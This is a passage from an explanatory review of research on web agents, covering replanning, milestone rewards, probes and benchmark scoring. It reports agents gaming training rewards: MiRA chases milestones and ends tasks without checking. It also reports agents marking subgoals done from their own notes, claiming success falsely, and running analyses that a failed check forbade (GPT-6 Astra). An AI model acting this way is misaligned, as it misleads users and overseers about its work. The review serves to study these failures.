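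Loading an old address has the same limits as the back button. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents be more cautious before actions that need special handling, such as making payments and sending emails. If the boots agent has already ordered size 41, returning to the product page won't cancel the order. The agent needs a new subgoal, such as finding the shop's cancellation form.

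## Does writing a new plan help?

An agent that returns to an earlier page may fail there again if it follows the same plan. Replanning lets it try something different. For example, if the shop's size filter doesn't respond, the boots agent could plan to search for "waterproof boots 42" instead. In experiments, replanning has usually helped weak agents, sometimes by a lot. But most of these experiments also gave the agent other help, such as more attempts or more time to think.

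### Plans in English and in PDDL

Aghzal and colleagues presented their study at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They tested three small models from 2025 on the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live: GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To get human plans for comparison, they had GPT-5 nano turn the benchmark's human-annotated key nodes into short lists of subgoals, which they then checked and corrected by hand.

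Each model planned the tasks once in plain English and once in PDDL. A PDDL plan for the boots might contain the step `(filter_by_size "42")`, which would come with a definition like this:

```
(:action filter_by_size
  :parameters (?size - string)
  :precondition (search-results-visible)
  :effect (size-filter-active))
```

The agent can take this step only when the page shows search results, and it succeeds if the filter is active afterward. The language model wrote the plan first and then the definitions to fit it, so PDDL served mainly as a strict writing format. Traditional planning software would instead search for a sequence of steps in which every precondition holds.

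The strict format seems to have helped. GPT-5 nano carried out its PDDL plans almost as well as the human plans, and better than its English plans, which were longer and relied on more guesses about the website. In one example, the English plan for finding a men's winter coat in size Large on clearance had eight steps. It relied on the shop having a clearance filter, and its last step was to broaden the size if nothing turned up, which would have dropped the user's size requirement.

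### Good plans, poor execution

Even with human plans, GPT-5 nano completed all the subgoals in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded in 36.4% of the tasks, so bad planning can't explain most of its failures. The next table shows how all three models did with human plans and how often they made certain errors.

| | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with human plans | 36.4% | 29.2% | 17.3% |
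| Actions that changed nothing on the page | 34.2% | about 25% | 41.2% |
| Failures in which the agent took the same action more than three times | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Web addresses opened that did not exist | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| Actions outside the required website | 16.7% | 16.9% | 14.7% |

An action that leaves the page unchanged isn't always a mistake. The agents' action for saving useful information, for example, may have no effect on the page. But Aghzal and colleagues saw agents repeat failed actions despite being told they had failed. Other errors came from misreading the page. An agent that had to filter job listings by the "Safety department" clicked a button labelled "Safety" and reached a page about the company's safety practices.

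The share of actions that were invalid depended heavily on how the model had to express them. When GPT-5 nano wrote out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because the target didn't exist. When it picked from a numbered list of possible actions, the share fell to 2%. It was 3% with the larger set of actions used for the main results, which let the agent search Google or open any address.

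Fewer invalid actions did not lead to better decisions. With the numbered list, the model tended to choose arbitrarily when it was uncertain. With the larger set, it often left the site, in one case going to Wikipedia when it should have used the sports site ESPN. Similarly, the boots agent might search Google when the shop's filter fails and end up in another shop.

GPT-5 nano judged the results of all three models, including its own. Aghzal and colleagues agreed with 41 of the 50 subgoal checks and 43 of the 50 final verdicts they reviewed, so these percentages are approximate.

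### Why did less human-like plans work better?

Aghzal and colleagues report that one round of replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed. But the new plans resembled the human plans less than the old ones did, as these figures for GPT-5 nano show.

| | English: first plan | English: new plan | PDDL: first plan | PDDL: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with one matching step | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
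| Human steps captured only in part | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Model's steps that match no human step | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Aghzal and colleagues think the new plans worked better because the agent had explored the website by then, which is plausible. A human plan may include "filter by size", but an agent that has failed to use the filter three times is better off with a clumsier plan it can carry out, such as opening product pages one by one. Splitting steps can help for the same reason. In 68% of the cases where an English plan split a human step, and 73% for PDDL plans, the agent could carry out the smaller steps although it had failed at the original one.

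The jump in missing PDDL steps, from 2.2% to 14.5%, may be partly due to counting steps the agent had already completed as missing. When the model classed its old plan as salvageable, it had to list only the remaining steps. But the share of missing steps did not rise for English plans, so this explanation holds only if the model continued its PDDL plans more often than its English ones, or omitted finished steps from its PDDL plans more consistently.

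The rise in subgoal completion is also hard to interpret, because the agent was graded on the subgoals in its own plan. If the new plan has easier subgoals, the agent can complete more of them without getting closer to the user's goal. The rise in task success doesn't have this problem, since the judge compared the result with the original request.

A more serious problem is that replanning also gave the agent another attempt, which may account for part of the gain. Aghzal and colleagues compared runs with and without replanning, but an agent that retried its old plan might also have succeeded more often, especially on live websites, where a page sometimes fails to load.

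Replanning barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three at carrying out subgoals. An agent that can't operate drop-down menus will probably fail under a new plan too, unless that plan avoids them.

### Checking milestones during the task

In a March 2026 study, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from a different problem, that of agents getting stuck midway. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort failed runs into four groups by fixed rules. For example, a run counted as stuck if it ended in identical actions or repeated a short sequence several times. Gemini agreed with human labels on 37 of 40 runs.

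The analyser also compares a failed run with successful ones to find the first important wrong decision. One task was to find a college in Pennsylvania where the television series *The Chair* was filmed. At step 3, the agent opened the Wikipedia page for a film of the same name, and every later step followed from that mistake. When an agent gets into a loop, the analyser marks the step where the loop began.

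On WebArena-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48.4% of its runs. Wang and colleagues gave it a list of subgoals, or milestones, that the same model had written in advance. At each step, the agent checked which milestones it had reached and which remained, and recorded the result as a row of ones and zeros. For the boots, [1, 1, 0, 0] might mean that the agent had searched and filtered but had not yet confirmed a suitable pair or ordered it.

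The agent then chose its next action to reach the first unfinished milestone. This is closer to retrying in a different way than to writing a new plan, because the actions can change while the milestones stay the same.

With these checks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. The table shows the failed runs as shares of all runs.

| Failure | Without milestone checks | With milestone checks |
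|---|---|---|
| Stuck midway | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| Stopped with the wrong result | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| No reasonable attempt | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Other | 11.1% | 8.9% |

The checks helped, but most of the stuck runs remained. Getting stuck accounted for about 64% of failures without the checks and 59% with them. Runs that stopped with the wrong result became slightly more common, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent reaching final pages it would not have reached before. Milestones wrongly marked as complete could also have caused the increase.

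In one of their examples, the agent had to review a to-do list on GitLab, the code-hosting site, and open the first item. It marked "review the list" as complete because it had listed the items in its own reasoning. That was reasonable here, but the evidence was the agent's own text, not a change on the website. An agent shopping for waterproof boots might tick off the waterproof check in the same way after writing "these look waterproof".

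The improvement also varied by site. The success rate rose from 30.0% to 50.0% on GitLab and from 13.3% to 28.9% in the shop, but by less than three points on the store's administration pages. On the forum, it fell by about five points, or one task.

Some of the gain may depend on how much the model thinks. When Wang and colleagues limited the agent with milestones to 256 tokens of thinking per step, it completed about 24% of the tasks, hardly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro without milestones. With 8,192 tokens, it completed about 32.5%, but each step took around 19 seconds instead of 6.5. With 16,384 tokens, success fell to about 26%. Letting the model decide how long to think worked best in practice, with 32.1% success at just under 17 seconds per step. Milestones therefore seem to help little unless the model has time to compare them with the page.

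The list of subgoals is a useful but imperfect guide. In tests with another agent, about 79% of the runs that completed every subgoal succeeded at the task, but about 40% of the successful runs skipped at least one subgoal. The share of subgoals completed was a better signal. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run would have the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. It makes sense to use such a list to notice when progress has stalled, but not to require every item.

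### Rewarding milestones in training

Wang and colleagues also used milestones to train Gemma3-12B, a small open model. Their method, called MiRA, adds a small reward for progress to the usual reward for completing the task:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,\big[P(s_{t+1}, g) - P(s_t, g)\big]$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward at step *t*, *g* is the task, and *s* is the state, meaning the current page plus the agent's earlier actions. *P* is a separate model's estimate of how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. The chosen weight α is 0.3. An action is rewarded if it increases the estimated progress and penalized if it reduces it.

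To train the progress model, Wang and colleagues took successful runs, noted when the agent completed each subgoal, and had progress rise linearly between those points. In one example, a run with three subgoals lasts nine steps. The agent completes the first subgoal at step 2 and the second at step 4, so progress is 1/3 after two steps, 1/2 after three and 2/3 after four. It then rises evenly to 1 at step 9, even though the agent has completed the last subgoal by step 6. The increase after step 6 rewards the agent for verifying its work and ending the task.

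If *P* is exactly right, each of the first four steps adds 1/6 to the progress and earns 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. Each of the last five adds 1/15 and earns 0.02. In total, the agent earns 0.3 for progress and 1 for finishing, so finishing still counts for much more than the milestones.

Because the formula rewards changes in progress, an agent should gain little by completing the same subgoal repeatedly. Suppose that setting the size filter raises *P* from 0.25 to 0.5. The agent gets 0.075 for setting the filter and loses 0.075 if it removes it again. The two don't fully cancel, because the training discounts each later step by 10%. Discounted back to the first step, the penalty is only 0.0675, which leaves a net gain of 0.0075. A stricter version of the formula would remove this gain by discounting the later progress estimate as well. It would also guarantee that the extra reward doesn't change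 which behaviour is best, a guarantee that Wang and colleagues accept their version lacks.

On a set of validation tasks, success was 30.9% without the extra reward for progress, 36.4% when its weight α was 0.3, and 25.5% when α was 0.8. When the weight was too high, the model learned to pursue milestones at the expense of the task.

The headline result is a rise from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, but milestones account for only part of it.

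| Training of Gemma3-12B | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.4% |
| Imitation of example runs | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without milestones | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with milestones (MiRA) | 43.0% |

About 24 of the 37 percentage points came from imitation learning, before any reinforcement learning. The 35.1% is the result for WebRL, an earlier training method. MiRA also scored about 35% when Wang and colleagues removed its progress reward, so the milestones seem to have contributed roughly eight points.

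Training also changed how the model failed. Stuck runs fell from about 33% after imitation to about 21% with MiRA, compared with about 25% for WebRL. But wrong endings rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to end tasks without confirming the result, because successful endings earn a large reward. They also say the automatic judge often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was correct. In the boots example, the agent would scroll less but might be quicker to order the wrong pair.

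Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the progress reward can't help with a subgoal the agent never reaches. If the boots agent can't get past the search page, it earns almost nothing, just as it would with the ordinary reward. MiRA is evidence for rewarding progress, not for replanning, since the trained model doesn't have to write a plan.

### Replanning to use a shortcut

An agent can replan because it has found something useful, as well as because something went wrong. The agent in *WebDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) first collects pages, then extracts the relevant facts, and finally analyses them or acts on them. At the start, it doesn't know which filters the site offers, so its plan is deliberately cautious. To find the most-reviewed products priced between $1,000 and $9,999, for example, it would plan to visit every page of the category and compare the products afterwards.

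At each step, the agent considers whether to revise its plan for collecting pages. If it sees a useful filter or sorting menu, it writes a new aim and plan; otherwise, it keeps the old ones. Most agents don't explicitly choose between keeping and replacing a subgoal, but this one comes close to doing so.

Yang and colleagues tested this on WebChoreArena, a set of longer tasks on WebArena's websites, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

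| Website | Success without replanning | Success with replanning | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 18.8% | 26.5% | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Forum | 19.8% | 20.9% | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Store administration | 12.9% | 13.6% | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Code hosting | 9.4% | 11.1% | 23.3 | 21.2 |

The gain in the shop was substantial, and the agent needed little more than half as many steps. Elsewhere, success rose by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Shops may offer more shortcuts that a cautious first plan leaves out, which would explain the difference. On the administration pages, according to Yang and colleagues, the agent can't complete the tasks without filters and sorting anyway, so replanning has less to add. The step counts may also make the method look more efficient than it is, since they include browsing steps but not the extra reasoning about the plan.

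In one task, the agent had to calculate the average price of all products in a category. It noticed a menu for the number of products per page and changed it from 12 to 36, which cut the number of pages by about two thirds. In another, it had to count one user's posts in every forum. It first planned to go through the forums in alphabetical order, but replaced that plan when it found that the user's profile page linked to a list of their posts.

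These examples suggest that an agent should replan when it finds a better method, not only after several failures. An agent that opens every page of a boots category is making steady progress, so a check for loops or failed subgoals would not interrupt it. But if a "delivered by Friday" filter appears on the third page, the agent should stop opening pages and use the filter.

### One plan, or a new one at every step?

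Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, compared following a fixed plan with writing a new plan at every step. They used 158 WebArena tasks that a simple agent had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. They ran each method five times per task and limited the fixed-plan agents to 30 actions.

The overall success rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, multiplied by its success rate on those tasks.

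| Model | When it plans | Solved at least once | Success on those tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Once | 5.1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Every step | 5.1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Once | 2.5% | 85% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Every step | 5.1% | 55% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Once | 5.7% | 53% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Every step | 9.5% | 39% | 3.7% |

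Zambrano and colleagues conclude that a fixed plan is more consistent, and for Qwen and Gemini this is true of the tasks that the agent could solve at all. But replanning at every step let these two models solve more of the tasks at least once, and their overall success rates were 0.7 points higher. Those differences are within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

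Besides how often they plan, the two setups also differ in how they use model calls. With a fixed plan, one call wrote the plan and separate calls chose the actions, whereas an agent that replanned at every step wrote the plan and chose the action in the same call. This may explain some of the difference in consistency.

An agent that keeps rewriting its plan can still fail because it has no reliable record of what it has done. In one task, the agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It entered the correct price, but instead of saving it, it reduced the new price by another 10%, and kept doing this until step 30. In another task, the agent had to find the walking time between two universities. In its updated plan, the agent wrongly treated the "Go" button as already clicked, so it waited for results until it ran out of steps.

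Zambrano and colleagues also varied the format of the fixed plan. The plan was a numbered list of subgoals, an unordered checklist of conditions to meet, a short narrative, or pseudocode. The next table gives the overall success rates when the same model wrote and carried out the plan.

| Model | Numbered list | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
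| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 5.6% |

The usual numbered list wasn't the best format for any of the three models, but no other format was best for all of them. Pseudocode didn't stand out, even though it can include a fallback in advance, such as "if there are no results, search for rain boots". The standard errors were 0.4 to 0.8 points, and the best of four formats was chosen after the fact, so these results justify trying several formats with a given model rather than adopting any one of them.

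Zambrano and colleagues go too far in attributing every success on these 158 tasks to planning. Their reason is that the agent without explicit plans had failed them all, but it had only five attempts per model. The number of unsolved tasks fell from 188 after one attempt per model to 158 after five, and would probably have fallen further with more. The planning agents had 195 attempts at each task, across all the combinations of model, format and timing, and solved 45 of the 158 at least once. An agent without a plan might also have solved some of them in that many attempts.

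### Would newer models gain as much?

All these results come from models that were small, old or both by late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in the tests of milestone checks, and GPT-4o was the only one in the test of WebDART's replanning. Yang and colleagues also ran WebDART with GPT-5, and it completed 31.2% of the WebChoreArena tasks, compared with 22.4% for the best of four other agents. But this compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replanning. The GPT-5 run probably didn't use replanning at all, because the GPT-4o scores in the same comparison match WebDART's scores without it.

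A stronger model could gain more from a new plan because it is better at carrying one out. GPT-5 nano benefited much more from replanning than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, which fits this idea. But a stronger model may already revise its plan in its ordinary reasoning, so a separate replanning step would add little.

In the tests by Kerboua and colleagues, newer agents usually ended their failed runs themselves. Replanning after repeated failures can't help an agent that wrongly marks its task as finished. If the boots agent orders a water-repellent pair and reports success, its records contain no failed subgoal, so nothing triggers a new plan.

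## Can the stated subgoal and the measurements be trusted?

Much of the evidence so far depends on agents' written notes, which researchers read to learn which subgoal an agent was pursuing. In some designs, a planner also uses the notes to decide what happens next. The notes are reliable evidence of the subgoal only if they match the agent's actions, and they are useful for controlling the agent only if they also influence those actions.

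It is easier to check whether the action an agent announces in its reasoning matches the action the software then carries out. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Orit Shahnovsky and Rotem Dror found that the two matched in about 82% of steps for a step-by-step agent and 89% for one that planned everything in advance, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The mismatches they describe are execution errors. For example, the agent wrote "scroll [direction=down]", but the software accepts only "scroll [down]", so nothing happened.

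A match between the stated subgoal and the agent's action doesn't show that the subgoal caused the action, because the model could have chosen a pair of boots before it wrote its reasons for choosing them. A direct test would be to edit only the subgoal in the agent's reasoning and check whether the next click changes. Research on models' internal states offers indirect evidence.

### Better clicks that the agent did not choose

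Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three open models shopping in WebShop. They first had to establish which of two products was the better one to click. For each candidate, they let the model finish the task 40 times after that click and averaged the final scores:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{40} R^{(c)}(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the click and *R* is the score of one continuation. If opening one pair of boots leads to an average score of 0.8 and opening another leads to 0.5, the first is the better click.

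They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to pick the better click from the model's hidden state (the numbers inside the network) before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often the probe and the agent were each right on the same decisions.

| Model | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
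| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In about two decisions out of five, the agent chose the worse click even though the probe could find the better one from the agent's hidden state. These decisions were not typical, because Luo and colleagues kept only pages on which the model, sampled 48 times, clicked at least two different products. The agents' own choices on these pages were right only about half the time.

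It is also unclear whether the models had evaluated the clicks. The probe learned from the results of many completed purchases, which the models never saw. It may combine clues in the hidden state, such as how well a product matches the request, in a way the models do not. A simple ranking by words shared between the product and the request was also a strong baseline. The safe conclusion is that useful information was available and the agent didn't use it well.

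Luo and colleagues also altered the hidden states to see whether the agent's choices would change. Shifting them along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. A second method, based on how hidden states differ between better and worse clicks, worked more reliably, especially in later layers. When they used the probe to pick the preferred click and this method to push the model towards it, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The gains for the other two models were about 0.03 and 0.04. This shows that the probe's information was useful, but because the probe supplied the preference, it doesn't show that the model normally uses that information.

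The prompts didn't ask for written reasoning, so the study compares actions with hidden information rather than with stated subgoals. It also covers only clicks on products. For the boots agent, such a probe might show which pair to open, but not whether to give up on the list and try another search.

### Writing down a failure and carrying on

Data analysis is a closer test of whether agents act on what they write. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks from industrial quality control, in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. Many decisions come in two versions with different data, one in which the agent should continue and one in which it should stop or take another route, so an agent can't do well by always stopping. On these paired decisions, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the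 time when they should not have.

Some of the errors came from wrong calculations, so Peng and colleagues looked at 272 decisions in which the agent had correctly computed and reported a value that ruled out continuing. The agent stopped or changed course correctly in only 71 (26%). In 174 of the other 201 cases, the value was in the agent's record before it ran the forbidden analysis.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to assess an electronics factory where inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The inspectors' judgements had to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.60 before anyone could rely on the reject counts. The first study gave 0.46. After the factory rewrote its criteria, a second study gave 0.55, still below the threshold, so the project should have ended. The agent wrote that the new criteria "did not validate measurement", then requested the reject counts and ran four more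 analyses on them. It planned to label the results "non-certifying", and it stated in its final report that the inspections had failed validation.

The agent's stated plan was an accurate guide to its next action, since it announced those analyses before running them. Its stated diagnosis was misleading, because it changed how the agent described its results but not what it did next. Someone who read only the sentence about the failed validation would have expected the agent to stop.

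The strict scoring makes agents look worse than they are. Peng and colleagues count any forbidden analysis as an error, even if the agent sets the result aside. They also asked certified experts to review a sample of the reports from 11 of the models. Among 32 decisions the automatic scoring had marked wrong, 17 reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action, while 15 withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative. Weighted to represent all such decisions, accuracy in the sample was 17% by the automatic score and 50% by the experts' judgement. A shopping agent has less room for such harmless errors, because it can't set aside an order it has placed as it could an analysis result.

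An agent may also report the right number but fail to treat it as a reason to stop. In a follow-up experiment, a prompt that stated the rules raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on decisions to stop by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no loss on decisions to continue. The same prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points. Telling agents that a justified stop counts as completing the task raised Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 models still stopped correctly less than half the time.

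### Predicting a need before the agent acts

An internal signal can be useful even if nobody knows whether it causes the agent's behavior. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tried to predict when an agent needs to shorten its history and when it needs to recall something it has removed. The boots agent, for example, would need to recall which pairs it had already rejected.

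The study covers 72,912 decision points in 2,521 runs. A language model labelled the points where the agent needed to compress or recall, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels from the hidden state just before the next action. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen point with the label scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, compared with 0.758 and 0.549 for predictions from simple facts such as the length of the history and the type of tool in use. The recall signal in particular therefore reflects more than how long the task has lasted.

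Wang and colleagues call their claims "predictive rather than causal". A hidden state may contain information about a need without that information affecting the agent's next action. The labels used to train the probes may also be wrong, because they are a language model's opinions of what the agent needed.

The system they built shows that a signal can be useful for prediction without identifying a cause. A frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B reads the recent history and signals when to compress it, while another model does the task, so the signal doesn't have to come from the model that acts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the acting model, the system cut token use by 73% on 260 tasks, and the average score barely changed (69.4 instead of 69.9). Similarly, a probe that predicted when an agent was about to drop a subgoal could provide a useful warning without explaining why the agent dropped it.

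### Comparing a run with a human's

In most studies of web agents, researchers have no access to hidden states and must judge the agent from its record. One way to do this is to compare that record with a person's. Shahnovsky and Dror carried out 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks themselves and wrote down every step, so their dataset contains human demonstrations rather than labelled agent runs. They then scored two agents with five metrics, using a language model to match steps that had the same meaning.

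| Metric | What it measures | Step-by-step agent | Agent with a full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | Share of the person's steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Recovery | Share of departures from the person's route after which the agent rejoined it | 36% | 31% |
| Repetitiveness | 100% minus the share of actions that repeat the previous one | 79% | 81% |
| Element accuracy | Share of steps in which the planned and performed actions match | 82% | 89% |
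| Partial success | Share of the required items present, for tasks that require several | 22% | 12% |

These metrics separate faults that a success rate would combine. The agent with a full plan repeated itself slightly less and carried out its announced actions more often, but it departed further from the human route. Shahnovsky and Dror suggest that the agent couldn't predict what the pages would look like. On a map task, for instance, its plan never switched the travel mode to walking.

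However, an agent can depart from the person's steps without making an error. The planning agent matched only 63% of the person's steps on the tasks it completed, so more than a third of those steps were unnecessary or replaceable. The recovery metric has the same weakness, because an agent that finds a better route and stays on it doesn't count as having recovered.

The success rates in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* are also unreliable. The paper reports overall rates of 38.4% and 36.3% for its two agents, but neither agent exceeds 13% on any of the five groups of websites, and an average can't be higher than its highest component. Shahnovsky and Dror note that the recovery rates are close to the overall success rates, but this similarity means little if the overall rates are wrong.

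### Did the new plan address the problem?

A human route is unnecessary if a judge can assess the agent's plan directly. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate LLM judges for different links between an agent's goal, plan and actions. The "Plan Quality" judge assesses whether the plan suits the goal. If the agent has replanned, this judge also assesses whether the new plan addresses what made the change necessary. The "Plan Adherence" judge compares the agent's actions with its plan, whether or not the plan is good.

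Suppose the filters return no boots. If the agent then plans to raise the price limit to 150 euros, the plan is bad, even if the agent carries it out perfectly. If the agent plans to search for "rain boots" but reopens the old list, the plan is good but the agent fails to adhere to it. A simple count of replans would not distinguish between the two cases.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 runs by research agents, in which people had marked 281 errors. The full set of judges found 95% of the errors, while a single general judge found about 54%. The result for plans is weaker, since only 14 errors concerned plan quality, and the relevant judge found ten of them while raising 17 flags that matched no marked error. The adherence judge found 58 of 65 errors and raised 53 such flags. Some of these unmatched flags were probably correct, because the researchers noticed that the judges sometimes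 found real errors that people had missed.

Plan quality was also the judgement that varied most when the same judge assessed the same run five times. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.63, and automatically rewriting the prompt raised it to 0.81. All these figures cover plan quality in general, so they don't show how well the judge assesses new plans. Both judges also need a visible plan, so Jia and colleagues left them out when they tested coding agents that didn't write one. Many web agents don't write one either.

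### When the benchmark is wrong

Studies of why agents fail usually start with runs that a benchmark marked as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 such runs from five web and desktop benchmarks and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of the runs, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%.

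On WebArena, five of the 23 verdicts were wrong. In one case, the checker rejected the agent's correct list of the five books it was asked for. Someone looking for agents that stop too early could easily have counted this run as an example. OSWorld contained a task about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. An agent that kept looking for the battery level would seem too persistent, and one that gave up would presumably still fail.

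The reviewers often disagreed. On 104 runs, including every case where the two LLM judges had differed, estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one LLM judge to 20.2% for one group of people. Across all 150 runs, the two LLM judges gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time, but agreed only moderately on why the genuine failures occurred (a kappa of 0.41). When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of wrongly rejected runs found fell from 14 to eight for one judge and from ten to six for the other. Why a run failed is therefore less certain than whether it failed, especially in studies that keep only text.

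Correcting published scores upwards by these percentages would be a mistake, because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures. They didn't measure how often a benchmark passes a run that should have failed. For example, a checker that looks only for boots in size 42 will accept an order that arrives on Monday, even if that is too late.

### What each method can detect

The methods differ mainly in whether they record what the agent wrote, what it did or what happened on the site.

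| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching plans or steps to a person's | Missing, added and split subgoals | Good alternative routes, and whether a subgoal worked | At least one human plan or demonstration per task |
| Human labels for every step | Work on subgoals that are finished or infeasible | What the agent could reasonably have known at the time | Over 5,000 hours for about 16,800 steps in OSWorld-Pro |
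| LLM judges | Many kinds of fault, including poor new plans | Many infeasible subgoals, as in OSWorld-Pro | Little per run, but people must first check the judge |
| Hidden state records, as in WebStep | Where two runs diverge, and which facts the agent saw before it committed | Whether the agent noticed those facts | Purpose-built websites |
| Replay after an induced error, as in ReTrace | Lasting side effects, such as a wrong item in the basket | Whether the agent would notice a subtler error of its own | Repeatable environments and many replays |
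| Probes of internal states | Information that the agent neither writes down nor acts on | Whether that information causes the action | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals |

A state record and the agent's notes are most useful together, because with only one of them it is hard to tell whether the agent missed a problem or noticed it and failed to act. If the agent writes "size filter set" when the record shows no active filter, it has a false belief and needs a better check. If it writes "the filter isn't working" and then opens boots in every size, it has recognised the problem but needs a way to turn that diagnosis into a new decision. Live shops don't provide a state record, so researchers studying real websites have to reconstruct one from screenshots and page code.

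### Scoring one order

Suppose a person buys the boots in seven steps: search for "waterproof boots", tick size 42, enter a maximum price of 120 euros, open the Alto boots, add them to the basket, open the checkout and place the order. An agent given the same request takes different steps. The shop and the agent's run are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | What the shop shows | Matches a human step? |
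|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "waterproof boots" | 40 pairs | Yes |
| 2 | Ticks size 42 | 15 pairs | Yes |
| 3 | Sorts by price, lowest first | The same 15 pairs in a new order | No |
| 4 | Opens the Brenta boots | 79 euros, "water-repellent" | No |
| 5 | Goes back | The sorted list | No |
| 6 | Opens the Corvo boots | 105 euros, waterproof, size 42 in stock | No |
| 7 | Clicks "Add to basket" | One pair of Corvo boots in size 42 | Yes |
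| 8 | Opens the checkout | Delivery on Thursday | Yes |
| 9 | Places the order | Order confirmed | Yes |

By Shahnovsky and Dror's metrics, the agent matched five of the seven human steps, for a step success of 71%. It never entered a maximum price or opened the Alto boots. The agent recovered once, so its recovery rate is 25% if steps 3 to 6 count as four separate departures and 100% if they count as one.

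Judged from a state record, the run is instead a complete success, with no wrong decision to keep or switch subgoals. The order meets all four of the user's constraints, and the shop had displayed every relevant fact before the agent placed it. Sorting by price was a reasonable substitute for the filter, and the agent was right to leave the water-repellent pair.

Suppose instead that the checkout shows delivery on Monday and the agent orders anyway. Its nine actions are the same, so its step success stays at 71% and its recovery rate doesn't change. The state record now shows that the order failed at step 9, where the agent should have gone back to look for another pair. If the agent had written "delivery date confirmed" at step 8, a judge reading only its notes would probably pass the order.
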